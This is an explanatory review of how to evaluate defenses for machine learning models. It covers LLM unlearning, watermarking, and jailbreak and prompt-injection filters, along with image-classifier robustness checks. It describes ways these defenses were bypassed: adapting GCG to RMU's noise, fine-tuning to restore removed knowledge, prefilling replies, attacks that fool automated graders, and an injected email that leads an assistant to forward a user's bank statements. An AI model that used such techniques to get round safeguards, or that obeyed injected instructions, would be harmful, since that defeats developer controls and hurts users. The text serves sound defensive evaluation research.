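# Evaluation protocols that would have caught broken unlearning, watermarking and jailbreak defenses

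## What each kind of defense claims, and what counts as breaking it

A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text from a large amount of existing text. It can answer questions and write code, and when connected to other software it can also send emails or edit files. People can also use these abilities to get help with weapons or fraud. A defense, here, is a method meant to stop a model from being misused or to make its output traceable. Researchers have published many defenses of three kinds: unlearning, which is meant to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model; watermarks, which hide a signal in what the model generates; and safeguards against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are inputs that make a model break its developer's rules or act against its user's wishes.

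Many of these defenses did well in their authors' own tests but failed when other people tested them. The same thing had happened earlier with defenses for image classifiers. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing classifiers against images altered to fool them, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues observed that most papers proposing a defense soon turned out to be wrong. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve defenses for language models and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Whether such a result refutes a defense depends on what its authors claimed, and different kinds of defense make quite different claims.

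### Unlearning

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) set out to strip open models of knowledge useful for biological and cyber attacks. To measure that knowledge, they first built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) from 4,157 multiple-choice questions on material close to the dangerous knowledge, leaving out the most sensitive parts. Their unlearning method, called CUT in the paper's first version and RMU in the revised one, trains the model on two bodies of text. On the forget set, which for biology consists of the research papers behind the questions, training pushes the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output) away from their old values. On the retain set, taken from Wikipedia, training penalizes any such shift. The method minimizes L = L_forget + α · L_retain, where α sets the weight given to preserving what the model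 should keep.

On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, RMU lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell by about one point. These figures come from *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024), which tested RMU from the attacker's side. Li and colleagues argued from similar results of their own that a jailbreak would gain an attacker little, because "even if they are jailbroken, unlearned models lack the knowledge" that a malicious user needs.

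A poor quiz score after unlearning does not show that a model has lost a fact, because the model may still hold the fact and fail to produce it. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines forgetting to mean that the system no longer exhibits or retains the knowledge. A quiz can check whether a model exhibits the knowledge, but checking whether it retains the knowledge requires a different kind of test.

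Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give retention an exact meaning. Take a fact that nobody could guess from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the model's weights after training and U the unlearning process. Then U has fully removed the fact if and only if

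I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Put differently, if the right answer had been 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after unlearning would look the same, apart from the randomness of training. Deeb and Roger approximate this with an attack. They split the removed facts at random, retrain the unlearned model on one part and quiz it on the other, having chosen the facts so that none of them helps anyone guess another. If the answers in the second part come back, the model held them all along.

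Łucki and colleagues use a rule of thumb with the same purpose. They consider unlearning to have failed if at least one method recovers significant accuracy, either without changing the weights or by training on data that has almost nothing to do with the removed knowledge. Both approaches exclude recovery by reteaching, because enough training on virology will teach any model virology, whether or not unlearning worked. Recovering supposedly removed knowledge without teaching it again therefore refutes an unlearning claim.

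The distinction between hiding knowledge and removing it is not sharp. Some researchers count how many training steps it takes to restore the lost knowledge, and treat quick recovery as proof that it was only hidden. Deeb and Roger object that the count has no baseline, since nobody knows how many steps a model would need if the knowledge were gone. Barez and colleagues note that a model may also rebuild a dangerous capability by combining harmless knowledge it was supposed to keep. An attacker who gets a synthesis route out of a model in that way has defeated the purpose of unlearning, but has not shown that the unlearned facts were still there. Deeb and Roger's definition covers facts, and it works best for arbitrary ones, such as dates.

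### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical signal in generated text or images that a detector can find. For example, a company's text generator might slightly favor certain words, in a pattern that depends on a secret key and that readers don't notice. A newspaper editor who suspects that a machine wrote a reader's letter could send it to the company, whose detector would check for the pattern.

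The usual claim for a watermark is that the signal survives ordinary handling, such as light editing of a text or compression of an image, and that the detector rarely flags human work. An attack refutes the claim by removing the signal while preserving the quality of the content. Quality has to be preserved because anyone can remove a watermark by replacing the content with something new. An evaluator therefore has to decide beforehand how to measure quality and how much loss is tolerable, to avoid disputes over whether the content was still useful after the watermark was removed.

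An attacker can also break a watermark by forging it, which means getting the detector to fire on text that the model never produced, perhaps to make the company that runs the model look responsible for a libel. If the designer claimed only that the mark is hard to remove, a forgery exposes a weakness but doesn't refute the claim. It may still be more damaging than removal for anyone who meant to use the detector as evidence of where a text came from.

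### Safeguards against jailbreaks and prompt injections

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to make the model comply anyway, for instance by presenting a request for weapon instructions as a scene in a novel. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. For example, she asks an assistant to summarize her inbox, and it follows a line in one of the emails telling it to forward her bank statements to a stranger. Nasr and colleagues distinguish the two by whose intent the attack defies, which is the model designer's in a jailbreak and the user's in a prompt injection. Jailbreaks mostly concern content that is dangerous to the public, while injections hurt particular people through leaked data, deleted files or messages they never authorized.

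A typical safeguard is a filter, a second and usually smaller model that reads each input and blocks whatever it classifies as an attack. Its developers normally claim that attacks rarely get through, as measured by the attack success rate, the share of attempted cases in which an attack reaches its stated goal. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defenses that screen a model's input, uses the standard form, the number of jailbroken conversations divided by the total number of conversations.

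Successful attacks are harder to count for jailbreaks than for injections. With an injection, the evaluator can often check a log to see whether the assistant forwarded the statements. A jailbreak succeeds only if the model answers a harmful request usefully, which requires judgment. *Breaking the Assumptions* requires "meaningful compliance" with the harmful intent. It uses an automated classifier to label responses and has three people check a sample of the labels.

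The choice of criterion can decide the result. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a test in which researchers sent unchanged requests several times, without any attack. The success rate was 100% when scored by the absence of refusal phrases, 50% when a language model graded the answers, and 42% by the researchers' own informal reading. The difference came from answers that contained no refusal but gave no real help.

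The test requests can also be flawed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) discusses an earlier comparison of jailbreaks in which political requests had the highest success rate of any category, above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The earlier paper described this as surprising because OpenAI's policy prohibited political activities. The later paper argues that the requests did not represent what the policy forbids, so a model that answered them may not have broken the policy. Showing that a safeguard is broken therefore requires a request that is actually harmful as well as an answer that helps with it.

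### The attacker that a claim assumes

These claims are meaningless without a threat model, a statement of what attackers want, what they know, what they can access and what resources they have. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defense. They argue that without one, critics can either refute the claim trivially, by choosing an attacker the defense was not designed to stop, or cannot refute it at all.

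The attacker's level of access varies most. Under white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can watch its internal states, as anyone who downloads an open model can. Under black-box access, the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. Nasr and colleagues subdivide the black-box case because some services also return the probability the model gave to each possible word, which an attacker can use to tell whether an attempt came close. Carlini and colleagues point out that a defense that is robust to white-box attackers is also robust to black-box ones, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

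Security engineers assume that every attacker knows how the defense works, a principle they trace to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who stated it in 1883. Designs leak, and a defense that relies on a secret design loses that protection once the design is published. The principle still allows a small secret, such as a cryptographic key. Carlini and colleagues require that the defender can easily replace the secret if it leaks, and that an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. A watermark key only partly meets the first condition, because a company can switch to a new key but everything it has already generated still carries the old mark.

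Static and adaptive attacks differ in how the attacker uses this knowledge. A static attack comes from a fixed list made before the defense existed, while an adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defense under test. Static lists are probably popular because they are easy to run and make results easy to compare. But a defense has to withstand the worst attacker within its threat model, not just the average one, and a list of older attacks may not represent that attacker. Carlini and colleagues illustrate the gap between average and worst case with a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so the tester will almost certainly report a perfect record. An adversary would search for the failure deliberately instead of drawing inputs at random.

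### Two readings of a low attack success rate

An attack can fail because the defense is strong or because the attack is weak, and a tester cannot tell which from the success rate alone. Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail because of a correctable error in applying them. Such errors are hard to catch because a failed attack is the result the defense's designer hoped for.

Li and colleagues tested their unlearning method, RMU, with GCG, an automated attack that uses the model's gradients to search for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a prompt. They used one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. They took care to check that the attack worked without the defense, and it succeeded against the original Yi-34B, a larger open model, in fewer than 50 steps. Against the unlearned version, it had produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps,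 which took more than seven hours on the processor they used. They took this as a sign of resilience.

Łucki and colleagues offer a different explanation. RMU injects noise into the model's activations when a hazardous topic comes up, and standard GCG copes badly with such noise. On this account, the attack failed because the defense disrupted its search, and the knowledge may have been in the model throughout. After they adapted GCG to the defense, it recovered a substantial part of the lost accuracy without changing the weights. GCG's success on the undefended model had shown that the attack works in general, but not that it works on a model with injected noise, which was what the evaluation needed to establish.

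A high attack success rate is much less ambiguous than a low one. If the scoring is sound and the attack stays within the threat model, one successful attack refutes a claim that no such attack exists. But no experiment can prove a defense robust, as Nasr and colleagues point out, and the most a tester can do is try hard to break it and fail.

### When a test would have flagged a defense

We need a rule for when a test "would have caught" a broken defense. Otherwise, the phrase means only that somebody eventually broke it. A workable rule is that evaluators could have run the test with the tools that existed when the defense appeared, and that the result would have contradicted the claim as the authors worded it. Carlini and colleagues used a similar idea in their checklist for image classifiers. They included each item because they knew of several broken evaluations in which following it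 would have revealed the flaw.

The evidence for such a verdict varies in strength. It is strongest when someone reruns the original evaluation with a single change and the claim fails, which demonstrates the verdict. The evidence on RPO, a 2024 defense that adds a specially optimized protective text to the model's prompt, comes close to this standard. Nasr and colleagues followed the original protocol, using a standard set of harmful requests, HarmBench, but substituted their own attacks. A gradient-based attack succeeded 96% of the time, and a reinforcement learning attack, in which an attacking model learns from its own failures, succeeded 98% of the time.

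The 96% result is better evidence of what RPO's evaluation could have found, because gradient-based search for adversarial prompts was public in 2023. The reinforcement-learning attack relies on a training algorithm published only in 2024, the same year as RPO, so it probably wasn't reasonable to expect RPO's evaluation to include it. Both figures contradict the claim that RPO prevents harmful answers to malicious inputs, but not the narrower claim that it blocks the attacks used to optimize it.

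More often a verdict is only inferred, as with the adapted GCG attack on RMU. Li and colleagues had looked at free-form answers to two prompts on Yi-34B, whereas Łucki and colleagues measured multiple-choice accuracy on Zephyr-7B, so the model and the measure changed along with the attack. Łucki and colleagues' version of GCG also built on a technique from July 2024, months after RMU. A competent attacker who had thought about the injected noise in early 2024 would probably have found something that worked, but no one has shown this, and an evaluator should say so.

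In other cases, the paper proposing the defense had already disclosed its weakness. Li and colleagues reported that further training on cybersecurity text restored the performance that RMU, their unlearning method, had removed. A critic who runs a fine-tuning test on RMU would be repeating that result. Li and colleagues placed fine-tuning outside their threat model, arguing that a company that keeps its weights private can always unlearn just before deploying the model. Carlini and colleagues maintain that an attack outside the stated threat model is useful research but does not break the defense.

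Most disputes over unlearning are complicated by the difference between claims about attackers and claims about the model. Li and colleagues made both. Their threat model limits the claim about attackers, but it does not limit in the same way the claim that the model lacks the knowledge. Łucki and colleagues brought the knowledge back by fine-tuning on ten examples unrelated to it, which is evidence against "lack the knowledge" whether or not a real attacker could do the same. The disclosure does not cover this result, because it concerned training on cybersecurity text, which might have taught the material anew. It is better to judge each claim separately than the paper as a whole, since one paper can earn different verdicts for different claims.

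Judging a defense by its paper's wording favors papers that claim little. If a paper claims only that one fixed list of attacks succeeds 1% of the time, it cannot be flagged because a different attack works, however weak the defense is. A defense that hasn't been flagged may therefore still be unsound.

Hindsight is the larger danger, because anyone who knows how a defense broke can describe a test that breaks it, and the test will look obvious. Checking when each tool became available helps rule out attacks that nobody could have run at the time. It also helps to state the test in general terms, such as "adapt the attack to whatever the defense does to the activations", and then ask whether a tester who had not seen the answer would have found the attack that worked. The same test can also be tried on defenses that have held up. An evaluator can always design a test severe enough to flag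 every broken defense, but it has little use if it also rejects the good ones. Carlini and colleagues noted that some of the strongest defenses known in 2019 did not satisfy every item on their own checklist.

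## Checking the attack and the scoring before trusting a low success rate

Image classifier researchers had to interpret failed attacks years before Li and colleagues did, and they devised sanity checks to help. A sanity check runs the attack in a setting where a sound attack must succeed. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the defense is no evidence that the defense works.

Most of these checks come from image classification, where an attacker tries to make a classifier mislabel an image by changing each pixel by at most a limit ε. A common limit is 0.031 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is too small a change for people to notice. The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. Most attacks follow the gradient. They compute how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error, move the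 image a little in the direction that raises the error, and repeat. A defense can disrupt this procedure without making the classifier any harder to fool.

### Five warning signs

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from a single machine learning conference, all of which claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven of them relied on useless gradients. Some contained a step that has no gradient, some added randomness, and some chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. Once the attackers had worked around these obstacles, they defeated six of the seven completely and one in part. They also listed five signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reason:

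- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one. An iterative attack can keep correcting its course, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, including ignore the gradient.
- An unbounded attack falls short of 100% success. With no limit on the changes, the attacker can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a truck, so a successful attack exists for every image.
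- Random sampling finds successful changes that the gradient attack missed. Blind guessing, even with 100,000 tries per image, should not beat a directed search.
- Raising the limit ε does not raise the success rate. Every change that a small limit permits is also permissible under a larger one.

Let S(ε) be the share of images for which at least one wrongly labeled version exists within the limit ε. A larger limit allows every version that a smaller one does, so S(ε₁) ≤ S(ε₂) whenever ε₁ < ε₂, and S reaches 1 when there is no limit. An attack's measured success rate is only a lower bound on S. If the measured rate falls as ε grows, or stays below 1 with no limit, the attack must be missing some wrongly labeled versions.

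One of the nine defenses showed such a sign in its own paper. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes six ones and four zeros. The row changes in jumps, which leaves the attacker without a usable gradient. Combined with adversarial training (training the classifier on attacked images), the defense kept 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack. Their black-box attack, which reused adversarial images made for a different model, did better and cut accuracy to 67%. Athalye and colleagues then computed gradients using a smooth approximation of the encoding, and accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training alone gives about 50%, so adding the encoding made the classifier less robust.

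The signs can appear only if someone runs both of the attacks being compared. Another of the nine defenses switches off neurons at random. Its designers tried only a one-step attack, so their paper could not show whether an iterative attack did worse. An iterative attack that averaged the gradient over ten random draws reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to 0%.

### The 2019 checklist

Carlini and colleagues built these comparisons into their 2019 guide and added others. One of the easiest is to double the number of attack steps. If the success rate rises, the attack had not finished, and the reported success rate is too low. For example, one defense combines several diverse models, and its designers reported 48% robust accuracy after attacking it with 10 steps. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, ran 100 steps and got 0%.

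Several other items isolate the part of a defense that might be interfering with the attack. If the defense is randomized, the tester can fix the randomness at a single value and attack again. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty. If the defense has several components, the tester can remove the ones meant to provide security and attack what is left. If the remainder still looks robust, some part that wasn't meant as protection is breaking the attack. The guide also notes that with a limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into a uniform gray square, so no classifier can beat random guessing at that limit unless the attack is bad. Anyone who introduces a new attack should first try it on models that are known to be weak or have been deliberately weakened.

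The guide describes its own items as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. It anticipates that completely ineffective defenses could satisfy all of them, and it warns against following the list without thinking about the particular defense. Pintor and colleagues point to thirteen later defenses whose evaluations again overstated their robustness. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of applying such advice, which takes judgment and time.

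### Planting a weakness for the attack to find

The five signs help only when something in the results looks odd. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) proposed a more active check. They build a copy of the defended model in which a successful attack certainly exists, then run the original attack on the copy. If the attack fails there, its failure on the original model is no longer a reason to believe the defense is robust, although the defense may still be.

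Their binarization test works on one image at a time. For a clean image x:

1. Sample some images well inside the limit ε around x, and others exactly at distance ε from x.
2. Run all of them through the defended classifier with its last layer removed. Call this part f*. It stays unchanged, because it usually contains whatever makes the defense hard to attack.
3. Train a new last layer, g, to give the inner images the label 0 and the boundary images the label 1. If g cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
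4. Attack the new classifier h = g ∘ f*, starting from x and using exactly the attack from the defense's original evaluation.

Every boundary image lies within the limit and has a different label from x, so each is a successful attack by construction. The test score is the share of images on which the attack finds any successful change, and the pass mark is 0.95. The tester also measures how often random guessing succeeds with about the same number of queries. If guessing succeeds nearly as often as the attack, the test is too easy to show much about the attack. Because a test that is too hard can fail good attacks, the recommended procedure starts with the hardest version, eases it until the attack nearly always succeeds, and then compares the attack with guessing.

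Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defenses, and the original evaluations of eleven failed. Later attacks had already broken most of these defenses, but not the one by Sarkar and colleagues (2021), which trains a classifier with the help of a teacher model. Its original attack scored 0.04, meaning that it found a successful change for only 4% of the images, although one existed for all of them. The testers then checked the code and found a bug that kept certain normalization statistics inside the model updating during the evaluation, so the model changed while the attack was running. With those statistics frozen and 75 attack steps instead of 20, the attack scored 1.0. The score of 0.04 had shown only that the original attack was weak, but the repaired attack refuted the defense's robustness claim by reducing the real defense's robust accuracy from the reported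 60.15% to 1% or less.

A defense that adds a detector for suspicious images needs two versions of the test, one where the attack must find a change that the detector lets through and one where it must find a change that the detector catches. An attack that ignores the detector will rarely set out to find the second kind. The original attack on Yang and colleagues' detector scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions. An attack that took the detector into account scored 0.99 and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

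The two misses had different causes. In the evaluation of a defense by Sen and colleagues, the attack worked, but the evaluation code gave it the classifier's predicted label instead of the true one. The attack therefore pushed each image away from the predicted label, which sometimes corrected the classifier when it was already wrong. The binarization test could not reveal this error because its new classifier is always right on the clean image, so the predicted and true labels are the same. A simpler check, looking for images that the classifier got wrong before the attack and right after it, probably would have revealed it.

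For Zhang and Wang's defense, the planted weakness was too easy to find. Random guessing found it more than 75% of the time, and none of the settings the testers tried made it harder to find.

The test caught eleven of the thirteen evaluations, all of which were flawed. The results give less information about how often it would reject a good attack. Four of the improved attacks also scored below 0.95, even though they had broken their defenses. An attack that fails the test may therefore be good enough to refute a security claim, even if a stronger one exists. But when an attack with a low score fails to break a defense, that failure isn't evidence that the defense is secure. The test takes little compute for classifiers, since the tester trains only one small layer per image, but a defense with an unusual last layer needs its own version.

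### Defenses that showed no signs and were still overrated

Many researchers concluded that a defense's robustness was real if it showed none of the five signs of gradient obfuscation. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that used this reasoning and gives a counterexample. Parametric Noise Injection adds random noise inside the network and learns during training how much to add. In one experiment, the same network kept 50.94% accuracy under a standard iterative attack without the noise and 60.60% with it. When the attack averaged the gradient over 25 random draws at each step, accuracy with the noise fell to 44.50%, lower than without the defense.

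That the defense shows none of the five signs is a finding of its own designers, which Popovic and colleagues accepted without testing it again. The better-documented counterexample comes from Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, who ran the checks themselves. An attack usually tries to raise the score of some wrong label, z_wrong, above the score of the true one, z_true, so it follows the gradient of

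z_wrong − z_true.

This gradient is the sum of two parts. If one part is much larger than the other and points the wrong way, the attack follows it and fails. In their toy example, the attack starts at 0 and can move anywhere between −2 and +2. The classifier is wrong at −2 but still right at +2. The gradient of the wrong label's score points toward −2, but the attack moves to +2 because the part that lowers the true label's score is much larger and points there.

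In such a case the gradient exists and is stable, so none of the five signs has to appear. Ma and colleagues checked four defenses for these signs. On all four, the iterative attack beat the one-step attack, black-box attacks did worse than white-box ones, random sampling found nothing new, and the unbounded attack reached 100% success. The defenses kept 61% to 73% accuracy under the standard attack. Accuracy fell to 39% to 45% under an attack that began by following the two parts of the gradient separately, and to 34% to 37% under AutoAttack, a standard collection of four attacks.

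They suspected label smoothing, a common training trick that makes a classifier less certain of its answers. To test this, they applied it to an ordinary network with no defense. The network's accuracy under the standard attack rose from 0% to nearly 11%, but their own attack still brought it to 0%.

Two of these four defenses were also among the thirteen in the binarization test. The test flagged adversarial interpolation, which the five signs had missed. Both checks missed feature scattering, the defense by Zhang and Wang. Running both can catch a broken defense that one check misses, but a broken defense can still pass both.

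The unbounded test can also flag a sound defense. Pintor and colleagues automated it by running an unlimited attack on ten images and reporting a problem if the attack fails on even one. It flagged the original evaluations of five of the seven defenses they re-evaluated, but missed the other two, whose robust accuracy fell from 32% and 74% to 1% or less on re-evaluation. It also flagged all six of the more recent, well-regarded defenses they examined. One of the six, a method by Carmon and colleagues that adds unlabeled training data, is also in the imbalanced-gradients study, where the strongest attacks left its accuracy at about 59.5%, close to what the supposedly unreliable attacks had measured. The test correctly detected that the unlimited attack sometimes failed, but the accuracy estimate it cast doubt on was roughly correct.

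### Unbounded tests for language models

The unbounded test works for classifiers because an attacker who can replace the whole image is certain to succeed. A version for language models needs a setting where the attacker is equally certain to succeed. The three settings below extend this reasoning by analogy and lack a comparable experimental record.

To check a jailbreak evaluation, the tester can write the beginning of the model's reply. A language model generates each piece of text based on what came before, so a reply that starts by complying is more likely to continue that way. A short opening can still fail against a real defense, because developers can train a model to break off a harmful answer halfway. The tester should therefore lengthen the opening until it contains the entire forbidden answer, which makes the reply a success by construction. If the evaluation still reports a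 failure, the software may have cut the reply short or the grader may be unable to recognize a harmful answer. To avoid writing anything dangerous, the tester can use a harmless topic that the model has been told to refuse. Any output filter has to be off during the test, since it is meant to block the finished answer.

For prompt injections, a similar test gives the assistant the attacker's instruction as the user's own request. An assistant should forward bank statements when its user asks it to. If it doesn't, perhaps because the test environment never connected it to the email program, its failure to forward them after an injection isn't evidence that it resists injections.

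Both tests expose faults in the software and the scoring, but they don't measure how well the attack searches, because the tester gives the attacker what the search was supposed to find. They would probably not have revealed why GCG failed against the unlearning method RMU, because the problem was in the search.

For unlearning, the tester can check the attack by training the model on the whole forget set, along with the quiz questions and their answers. Almost any working model should then answer the questions correctly. If it can't, the training has gone wrong, perhaps because the steps were too small to change anything or so large that they wrecked the model. Success is not evidence against the unlearning, because this training teaches the model the answers again. Li and colleagues in effect ran part of this test with their further training on cybersecurity text. The check matters most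 for methods meant to withstand retraining, such as TAR and RepNoise, where the results of later re-tests depended on how the tester ran the training.

Evaluators can check a watermark detector by having a person completely rewrite watermarked text without the model's help. The detector should flag these rewrites no more often than other human writing. If it flags them more often, it is too sensitive or set up wrongly. The same rewrites test the quality measure that any claim of watermark removal relies on. A good rewrite that keeps the meaning should pass. If it fails, the measure is tracking similarity to the original wording and will wrongly count successful removals as failures.

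A planted weakness could test the search itself, which these checks leave out. For RMU, a tester could train a copy of the model in which a secret string of words switches the noise off, then see whether GCG finds that string or another that works. The tester would need to set the difficulty carefully. A vocabulary of 32,000 entries allows about 33 trillion strings of three entries, and if near misses don't reduce the noise at all, even an excellent attack would fail. The tester could plant many such strings, or make partial matches reduce the noise a little, and use random guessing to judge the difficulty, as in the binarization test. Zimmermann and colleagues worked only with image classifiers, and it is not clear whether anyone has run an equivalent test on a defended language model.

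### Checking the scoring

A good attack can still get a misleading score, sometimes because of a simple bug. Pintor and colleagues found that the four most widely used libraries implemented a standard iterative attack so that it returned the last image tried, even if an earlier one had fooled the classifier. In one re-tested evaluation, this bug discarded successes on 23% of the images. Attacks on language models also make many attempts in sequence, so an evaluator should score all of them, not just the last.

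Averages can hide successes too. Suppose one attack works on half of the harmful requests and a second attack works on the other half. Reported separately, each has a 50% success rate, but an attacker who tries both gets an answer to every request. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend taking the best attack for each example before averaging. For a set of attacks A, with s(a, x) equal to 1 if attack a succeeds on request x and 0 otherwise, the number to report is

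mean over x of [ max over a in A of s(a, x) ],

and not the largest of the separate averages.

Classifiers have one advantage here, since anyone can check whether a label is right. Language models need a grader, usually another model, to decide whether an answer is harmful and useful. Let p be the true success rate, c the share of real successes that the grader catches, and f the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. The measured rate is then

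m = c·p + f·(1 − p).

If a grader catches half of the successful attacks and mislabels 1% of the failed ones as successes, a true success rate of 20% is measured as 10.8%. With the same grader, the measured rate for a perfect defense would be 1%. An evaluator who has estimated the grader's two rates from human labels can use them to estimate the true success rate from the measured one.

This correction assumes that f stays the same, but it may change under attack. Many automated attacks use a grader's score to choose the next attempt, so they can end up optimizing for answers that fool the grader. For example, a grader might give a high score to a confident list of steps that contains nothing dangerous, and the attack would then elicit more answers like it. Nasr and colleagues used attacks of this kind and checked all of their attacks by hand to make sure that none exploited the scoring.

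Someone who claims that a defense works needs to read the attacks graded as failures, because any missed successes would be among them, while someone who claims that a defense is broken needs to read the graded successes. Suppose a grader labels 10 of 1,000 conversations as jailbroken, and a reviewer reads 100 of the other 990 at random and finds no mistakes. At 95% confidence, up to about 3% of the 990 could still be missed jailbreaks, so the true rate could be about 4% instead of the reported 1%. Confirming a very low rate therefore takes a lot of reading, probably more work than any other check in this section.

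An attack can also appear to succeed only because it damaged the model, which easily happens when an attacker retrains the model or alters its internal activations. The damaged model may no longer refuse anything, so a grader that looks for refusals will count every reply as a success, even though the replies are useless to a criminal. The evaluator should therefore test the model's general ability before and after the attack, and decide beforehand how large a drop is acceptable. The same test guards against the opposite error, where clumsy retraining destroys the model's ability to answer anything and the evaluator mistakes its failure to answer questions about viruses for tamper resistance.

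### Defenses that these checks would have flagged

A failed sanity check shows that an evaluation is unreliable, but the defense may still work as claimed. Flagging a defense in the stricter sense also requires repairing the attack and showing that the claim fails. The table lists cases where a sanity check failed and a repaired attack disproved the claim.

| Defense | Check | What the check found | Robust accuracy, before and after the repair | Verdict |
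|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Compare black-box and white-box attacks | The black-box attack did better | 80% to 30% | Already disclosed, in the paper's own numbers |
| Ensemble of diverse models | Increase the number of attack steps | 10 steps were too few | 48% to 0% | Demonstrated |
| Defensive distillation | Remove the limit on the attack | The attack failed on 10 of 10 images | 95% to 1% | Demonstrated |
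| Sarkar and colleagues | Plant a weakness | Score of 0.04 | 60.15% to 1% or less | Demonstrated |
| Yang and colleagues | Plant a weakness | Scores of 0.26 and 0.63 | 99% to below 12% | Demonstrated |
| Parametric Noise Injection | Average over the noise | The apparent gain disappeared | 60.60% to 44.50% | Inferred |

The ensemble is the clearest case, because a single change to the original attack was enough and any tester could have made it. Attacking defensive distillation, an early defense that trains a classifier to give extremely confident answers, required computing the gradient differently. The conclusion about Parametric Noise Injection is only an inference, because Popovic and colleagues used their own training procedure. Averaging over noise was already a public technique in 2017.

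The two cases with planted weaknesses involve some hindsight, since the binarization test appeared only in 2022. The 2019 guide had already suggested trying new attacks on deliberately weakened models, but it didn't explain how to build such a model for a given defense. A careful tester could have worked out how, and the bug in the evaluation of Sarkar and colleagues' defense was visible to anyone who read the code.

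Among language-model defenses, RMU is the most plausible candidate. Li and colleagues tried GCG on the undefended model, which is one of the checks on the 2019 list, and GCG passed. Testing GCG on a weakness planted behind the injected noise would probably have exposed the problem. This is an inference, and it applies only to the evidence from GCG. A tester would still have needed an attack designed around the noise to contradict the claim about the knowledge itself.

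## Freezing the defense, then designing attacks against it

An attack can pass every sanity check and still be wrong for a given defense, as GCG was for RMU until Łucki and colleagues adapted it to the injected noise. Carlini and colleagues warned in 2019 that running the best published attack with its default settings is not enough, because its developers tuned those settings on older defenses. They advised testers to ask why the new defense might stop existing attacks, then change the attack or design another.

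### The procedure

The designer has to finish the defense before the attacker starts. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defense has been completely specified, by an attacker who knows how it works and is limited only by the threat model. If the designer then changes the defense, the attacker can design a new attack against the new version. Athalye and colleagues compare the final attack to a machine learning model's test data, which developers hold back until the model is finished.

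Suppose a designer finds that injections disguised as calendar notices get past a filter, trains the filter on calendar notices, and runs the same injections again. An attack success rate of 0% would show only that the filter now blocks those injections. A commercial filter that changes every month would in principle need a new evaluation after each update.

A full evaluation has five steps:

1. The designer fixes the defense, including its weights, prompts and detection thresholds, and releases the code along with an easy way to query the system.
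2. The attacker studies how the defense works, first in the paper and then in the code, and writes down reasons why it might fail.
3. The attacker chooses an attack aimed at the likeliest weak point, starting with the simplest one that could work.
4. The attacker improves the attack using feedback from the defended system. If it keeps failing, the attacker revises the guess about the weak point too.
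5. Someone reads the successful attacks and confirms that each one did what the defense is supposed to prevent.

### Thirteen image defenses

Designers can run adaptive attacks and still miss the weakness. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) observed that almost no designers of image defenses tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. To test the newer defenses, they picked thirteen from three leading machine learning conferences, choosing for variety before knowing whether the attacks would work. They got past all thirteen, and most of the defended classifiers did no better under attack than undefended ones. The thirteen included the ensemble of diverse models and the defense by Sen and colleagues, both discussed in the previous section. Tramèr and colleagues contacted all the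 designers before publishing. One team did not reply, and the rest agreed that the attacks worked.

Evaluators often made the mistake of reusing an attack adapted to an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that attack papers were partly responsible, since they usually present the attack that worked and leave out how its inventors found it and what they tried first. They therefore described how they developed each of their own attacks, starting with their first reading of the defense paper. They needed no new techniques, and concluded that the problem with the evaluations was "methodological rather than technical."

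The attacks by Tramèr and colleagues were consistently simpler than the ones the defenses' designers had tried. A complicated defense often depends on one or two components, and an attack on those alone is easier to optimize and debug. One defense, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which values survive, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient is useless, as the designers intended. When a function is hard to differentiate, Tramèr and colleagues recommend trying attacks that don't use the gradient and instead only query the model and compare its scores.

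For defenses that detect suspicious images, they often used a different objective. They took an ordinary image of another class, say a truck, and altered the picture of the cat until the network's internal values resembled those for the truck. A detector that checks those values then has little basis for flagging the altered picture.

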